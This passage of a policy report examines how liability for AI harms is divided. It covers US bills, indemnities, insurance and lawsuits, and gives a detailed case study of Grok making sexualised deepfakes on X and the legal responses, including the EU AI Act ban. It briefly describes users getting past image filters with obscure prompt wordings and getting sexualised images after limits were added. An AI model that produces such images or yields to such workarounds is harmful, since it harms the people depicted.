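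Bills in Congress would divide responsibility very differently. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would class AI systems as products and let people sue developers under federal law for unsafe designs and missing warnings. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced three months earlier, would protect developers from many suits over errors when professionals such as doctors use their systems, if the developers publish certain technical information. The AI LEAD Act would make it easier for the patient to sue the provider, while the RISE Act would probably put more of the responsibility on the pharmacist.

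The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer. This rule fits the Hugging Face attack better than it fits a case in which the user wanted the harm.

### Indemnities and insurance

Companies in a supply chain often agree in advance who will bear the cost of a lawsuit. In an indemnity clause, one company promises to cover another's losses from certain claims. For example, a provider might promise to cover copyright claims over its model's output, while a customer promises to cover claims from breaking the usage policy. These promises usually have conditions, so the customer might lose its protection by fine-tuning the model or switching off a filter.

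In the EU, an indemnity only decides who pays in the end, and the patient can still claim from any manufacturer that is liable under the directive. The directive also lets a small software supplier and a larger manufacturer agree that the manufacturer won't recover the compensation it pays from the supplier. This would protect a six-person firm whose component went into a big company's product, but it does much less for one that buys its model from a big company, because that firm is the manufacturer of the finished product.

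An indemnity can also weaken the incentive to prevent harm. If the pharmacy promises to cover all the provider's losses, the provider has little reason to add the filter. That is fine if the pharmacy checks its drafts and can pay. But if the pharmacy has only $50,000 and the patient is owed $1 million, the promise is nearly worthless, so a sensible provider would ask for proof of insurance.

Liability insurance makes it more likely that a victim gets paid. An insurer can also charge careful companies less or insist on precautions, such as a pharmacist's check. Without such terms, insurance may make a company less careful, because the insurer will pay for the harm. Policies commonly exclude harm that the insured person causes deliberately, so a criminal's insurance is unlikely to help the victim.

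General-purpose models are awkward to insure because one fault can affect many customers at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 pharmacies, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in a year. If their errors are independent, it can expect about ten claims and will rarely see more than 20. If they all use the same model and can only fail together, there is a 99% chance of no claims and a 1% chance of 1,000, which would cost $1 billion. The average cost is $10 million either way, but in the second case the insurer needs far more money in reserve.

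Some insurers would prefer not to cover harm from generative AI. In January 2026, Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional clauses that exclude such harm from general business policies. A small firm might not notice the exclusion until it makes a claim.

### Lawsuits as an alternative to detailed rules

Liability has an advantage when nobody yet knows which precautions work. Before requiring the filter, a regulator would have to know its cost, its effect and how many pharmacies check their drafts. If the companies have to pay for injuries, they have a reason to find these things out themselves. Courts can also deal with harms that lawmakers haven't considered. Garcia sued in 2024, before New York and California passed their laws on companion chatbots.

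But the threat of lawsuits deters a company only if the people it harms can sue and win. The pharmacy's patient knows that she was injured and can find the prescription. A rejected job applicant may not know that software ranked her, and even if she suspects bias, it may have lowered her chance of an interview by only a few percentage points. She is unlikely to hire a lawyer over that, although the same fault may affect thousands of people. Group lawsuits help only if someone first discovers the pattern.

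Lawsuits are also slow. Garcia's son died in February 2024. The court did not rule until May 2025 that most of her claims could continue, and the case settled eight months later. AI companies release several new models in that time. A settlement can compensate a family, but it leaves other companies without a ruling on what reasonable care requires.

For the largest harms, even a certain and immediate judgment would deter too little. Suppose a company worth $50 billion releases a model with a one-in-10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $100 million, but the company can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is only $5 million. Spending $20 million to remove the risk would leave the company worse off, even though it would prevent $100 million in expected harm. Compulsory insurance would help only up to the amount insurers were willing to cover. This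 is a strong reason to require precautions against engineered pandemics before a model is released.

Detailed rules can also make lawsuits easier, because a victim who can point to a specific broken rule has much less to prove about how a model works. Under the EU directive, a court presumes that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. The preamble gives the example of a product that lacks legally required logging. In the US, breaking a safety law can itself count as negligence. Conway let Garcia pursue such a claim under a Florida law against the sexual exploitation of children online.

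## Sexual deepfakes: one harm regulated at every point

A sexual deepfake is a realistic AI-made image, video or recording that shows an identifiable person naked or in a sexual act that never took place. Damages are a poor remedy, because nobody can recall every copy and the person who made it may be anonymous or a minor. Lawmakers have therefore written rules for every stage, covering the user who chooses the victim and types the request, the provider whose model makes the image, the app that may sell the service, and the platform that spreads the result. Because these rules all address the same harm, they are easier to compare than in other areas, where the rules for each stage mostly address different harms.

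### What Grok's users did

In the best-known case, one company owned most of this chain. Elon Musk's xAI built the chatbot Grok and also owned X, the social network where Grok posted its pictures. On 29 December 2025, X began letting users alter real photographs by typing an instruction, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. People used the feature to alter photographs of others, including children, so that they appeared undressed, in bikinis or in sexual poses.

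The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok made in 11 days. It classed 12,995 of the sampled images (65%) as sexualised, which scales up to about 3 million overall, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The New York Times (2026) more cautiously estimated that Grok posted 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days, at least 41% of its posts.

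With a sample that large, chance could shift the estimate of 3 million by only about 30,000 either way. CCDH's estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children is less exact because it rests on only about 100 pictures in the sample, so chance could shift it by about 5,000 either way. A bigger uncertainty is what the numbers mean, because "sexualised" includes people in bikinis and a picture doesn't show whether the person in it agreed.

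X restricted the feature to paying users on 9 January and added technical limits on undressing people on 14 January. The flow of sexualised images slowed after the first change but didn't stop, according to *Millions of Sexualized Images on X in Days, New Estimates Suggest* (2026), a summary of the *New York Times* analysis. A paywall puts off casual users and leaves a record of who paid, but it doesn't block requests from people who pay. After the second change, Reuters reporters who tested Grok later that month still got sexualised pictures of colleagues in most of their attempts.

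Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok within two weeks of the feature's launch, but this also cut off everyone who used it for other purposes. Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, opened an investigation in January that could lead to a fine of up to 10% of X's worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Ofcom was still issuing updates nine months later (Ofcom, 2026). The European Commission also opened an investigation in January, and *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) still treated it as unfinished on 3 December.

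### Punishing the person who asks

X said in January that users who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. Criminal law takes the same approach, but what counts as a crime varies.

In England and Wales, sharing a sexual deepfake without consent has been an offence since January 2024. In 2025, Parliament also made it an offence to create or request one, but the government brought this into force only in February 2026, after the Grok images had spread. In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 made it a federal crime to knowingly publish such an image, with up to two years in prison if it shows an adult and three if it shows a minor. An EU directive gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise making a sexual deepfake and then sharing it publicly, where this is likely to cause serious harm. A man who makes a sexual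 deepfake of an adult colleague and keeps it on his phone would therefore commit an offence in England, but not under the American act or the EU directive's minimum.

Police and courts handle offenders one at a time. If police opened a case for one in every 1,000 of the images that CCDH estimated, 11 days of Grok images would lead to about 3,000 cases, many of them against people in other countries. The evidence on deterrence is discouraging, since sharing sexual deepfakes was already a crime in both England and the US when the wave began. But it isn't conclusive, because the American definition requires uncovered intimate parts or sexual conduct, so users who asked for bikinis may have broken no federal law on deepfakes.

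Unlike the other instruments, criminal law can reach a person who runs an open-weight image model at home, where no provider, app store or platform monitors its use.

### Removing the image

Since 19 May 2026, the TAKE IT DOWN Act has also required platforms that host users' posts to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it shows, and to make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, enforces this requirement.

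Two days is faster than a trial, but at the rate CCDH estimated, Grok would have made about 550,000 more sexualised images in that time. The victim also has to find the picture before she can report it, and a cropped or recoloured copy may not count as identical. The Act also gives platforms a reason to remove too much. It protects them from liability when they take down a lawful image in good faith, so a platform facing a deadline will usually delete an image even when the request is doubtful.

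The most relevant evidence on removal predates the duty. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. After X removed a post, anyone with the direct link could still open the image, so a regulator that checked only whether the post was gone would have missed that the image was still available.

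British and EU law also require platforms to act before anyone complains. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their own services. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that Grok is either part of X or a related system, so X should have assessed it. If platforms can decide which products to assess, the duty covers only the risks they choose to report.

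### Nudification apps and the stores that carry them

Some services do little except turn photographs of people into fake nudes. In *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh describes a post on the platform that asked readers whether they had ever wanted to see a neighbour or a girl they knew without clothes. Marsh works for AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group that says X blocked its research into the problem.

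Nudification services depend on other companies for customers and payments, and those companies can act within days. In January 2026, the Tech Transparency Project, an American research group, found dozens of nudification apps in Apple's and Google's app stores. Both companies removed some of them after hearing of the findings, although their rules already banned such apps.

Lawsuits take longer. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudification websites in August 2024 and reported the following year that ten were offline or no longer reachable from California. This is evidence that the lawsuit affected the sites, but it doesn't show that fewer images were made, since customers may have moved to other sites. Britain has made it a crime to make or supply such tools, and the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives police guidance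 on the new offences.

App stores are much less likely to act against a general-purpose product than against a nudification app. Three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok in January 2026, and both companies kept them. Lawful users lose almost nothing when a nudification app is removed, but removing X would have cut off millions of people who had never used Grok.

### The EU's ban on the systems themselves

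Members of the European Parliament had pushed for a ban since the Grok scandal, according to The Next Web's *Brussels strikes deal to thin out AI Act and outlaw nudification apps*. They got one in the July 2026 amendments to the AI Act, which the European Parliament approved by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. It has applied since 2 December 2026. These are the operative words of the European Union regulation, in Article 5 of the amended Act:

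| Part of the ban | Wording |
|---|---|
| Conduct involving an AI system | "the placing on the market, the putting into service or the use" |
| What the system generates or manipulates | "realistic images, videos, audio or similar material" |
| What the material shows | "an identifiable natural person’s intimate parts", or such a person "engaged in sexually explicit activities" |
| What makes it unlawful | The lack of that person's "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent" |
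| When a provider breaks the ban | Such material is "the intended purpose" of the system, or is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without requiring significant technical modification" and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards" |
| When a deployer breaks the ban | It uses the system "for the purpose of generating or manipulating such material" |

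A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material, where consent is irrelevant. The only exception is a defence under national law, such as one for police investigating a crime or testers checking a system's safeguards.

The ban applies to the company that supplies a system and to any organisation that uses it to make such images. It probably doesn't apply to most of the people who type the requests, because the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal use. If a schoolboy uses an app to make a fake nude from a classmate's photograph, the company that supplied the app may be in breach of the Act, but his own conduct is a matter for criminal law.

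The ban also leaves out many of the pictures that caused the scandal. According to the regulation's preamble, the ban doesn't cover realistic images of partly dressed people if the images show no intimate parts or sexual activity. A system that put any woman into an ordinary bikini on request could therefore comply. Neither count of Grok's images shows how many the ban would have covered.

### A general-purpose system with imperfect safeguards

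An image generator that can draw people can usually draw them naked, so a ban on every system capable of it would cover most of the market. The preamble says that providers may develop that ability. A provider that doesn't intend such images breaks the ban only if users can foreseeably and repeatedly generate them and its safeguards are inadequate.

The preamble gives examples of safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, and letting people report abuse. The measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood, taking into account the tricks users can be expected to try. The provider must also correct misuse it observes or hears about.

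A provider with good filters hasn't necessarily broken the law if one user finds an obscure wording that gets a nude image past them, but it probably has if the wording spreads on a forum and the provider doesn't block it. A nudification app can't rely on this defence, since its purpose is to make such images. It would have to obtain the consent of each person depicted and be able to prove it.

It is hard to say how good a filter has to be. Article 5 requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the images, while the preamble also accepts a sufficient reduction. At the scale CCDH estimated, a filter that stopped 99% of sexualised images would still have let through about 30,000 in 11 days. The Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban and is taking comments until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

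The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, and small and medium-sized firms again face the lower of the two (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A nudification service with a turnover of €1 million could therefore be fined no more than €70,000. An order to leave the market or a criminal charge against the owners is a more serious threat to such a business than the fine.

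The Commission enforces the ban for AI built into very large platforms, which would include Grok on X. The preamble makes the platform's DSA risk assessment the "first point of entry" for examining such a system. This is awkward because X's reports left Grok out, although the AI Office can still investigate on its own. National authorities handle most stand-alone apps. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission who their contact point for this work was, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

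The ban is too new for there to be evidence of its effect, and some critics doubt that Europe needed it. Vergnolle asks whether vigorously enforcing existing rules would have been better than adding new ones. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from a network of digital-rights groups, accepts that the harm is real but objects that lawmakers rushed the ban and bypassed the Act's procedure for reviewing prohibited practices. Vergnolle's point is persuasive for X, which already had a duty to assess its risks, but weaker for a small nudification website, because the DSA's risk assessments apply only to very large platforms and search engines. The ban also works earlier than a removal duty, because a provider that complies prevents the image from being made rather than removing it after a victim finds it.

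### Why providers can do more about this harm than most

Lawmakers can describe the forbidden output in one sentence, even if they disagree about borderline cases such as images of people in bikinis. The output also has very few lawful uses. A provider that refuses to generate realistic nudes of real people will turn away some consenting adults and a few doctors and artists, but the rest of its product will work as before.

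Software can also recognise most of these images without knowing why somebody wants them. CCDH sorted its sample with GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that was already old. Red Hot Cyber reports that the model had an F1 score of 95%, a measure that combines the share of target images it finds with the share of its flags that are correct. The researchers then checked the images of children by hand. If a campaign group could do this from outside, xAI could have run a similar check on each picture before posting it.

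Wrongly blocking an image matters less than wrongly flagging a user as violent. Suppose a filter catches 95% of sexualised images and wrongly blocks 5% of the others. If 65% of all images are sexualised, as in CCDH's sample, 97% of the blocked images are sexualised. On an ordinary image service, where perhaps one image in 1,000 is sexualised, only about 2% of the blocked images are. But a user whose image is wrongly blocked loses only that picture, and the provider can let them try again, whereas someone wrongly flagged as violent may be visited by the police.

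Consent is the exception, because nothing in an image proves it, as Narayanan and Kapoor conceded. A provider can avoid this problem by refusing to make sexual images of any real adult, or by asking for proof of consent. Both measures are crude, but they hinder little legitimate use because so few people have a good reason to request these images.

The same approach fails for harms that depend on what somebody does with the output:

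| Output | What would make it harmful | What a blanket refusal would cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual image of a child | Nothing further | Almost nothing |
| Realistic nude of a real adult | Lack of consent | A few lawful uses |
| Video of a celebrity recommending an investment | The celebrity never agreed, or the investment is fake | Genuine advertising and satire |
| Email asking a customer to confirm a payment | The sender isn't the company it claims to be | A large part of office work |
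| Program that breaks into a network | The network's owner hasn't agreed | Security testing |

The last three are like Narayanan and Kapoor's phishing email, because the harm depends on facts the model usually can't check. The law therefore has to rely more on companies that can see who is involved.

The European Commission took that approach to fraud in the same week that the deepfake ban began. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), it provisionally concluded that Meta had failed to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam advertisements, some of which used AI to impersonate public figures. Its suggested remedies include verifying who is behind each advertisement, exchanging warnings with banks and training reviewers to recognise scams, but none requires an AI model to refuse to write an advertisement.
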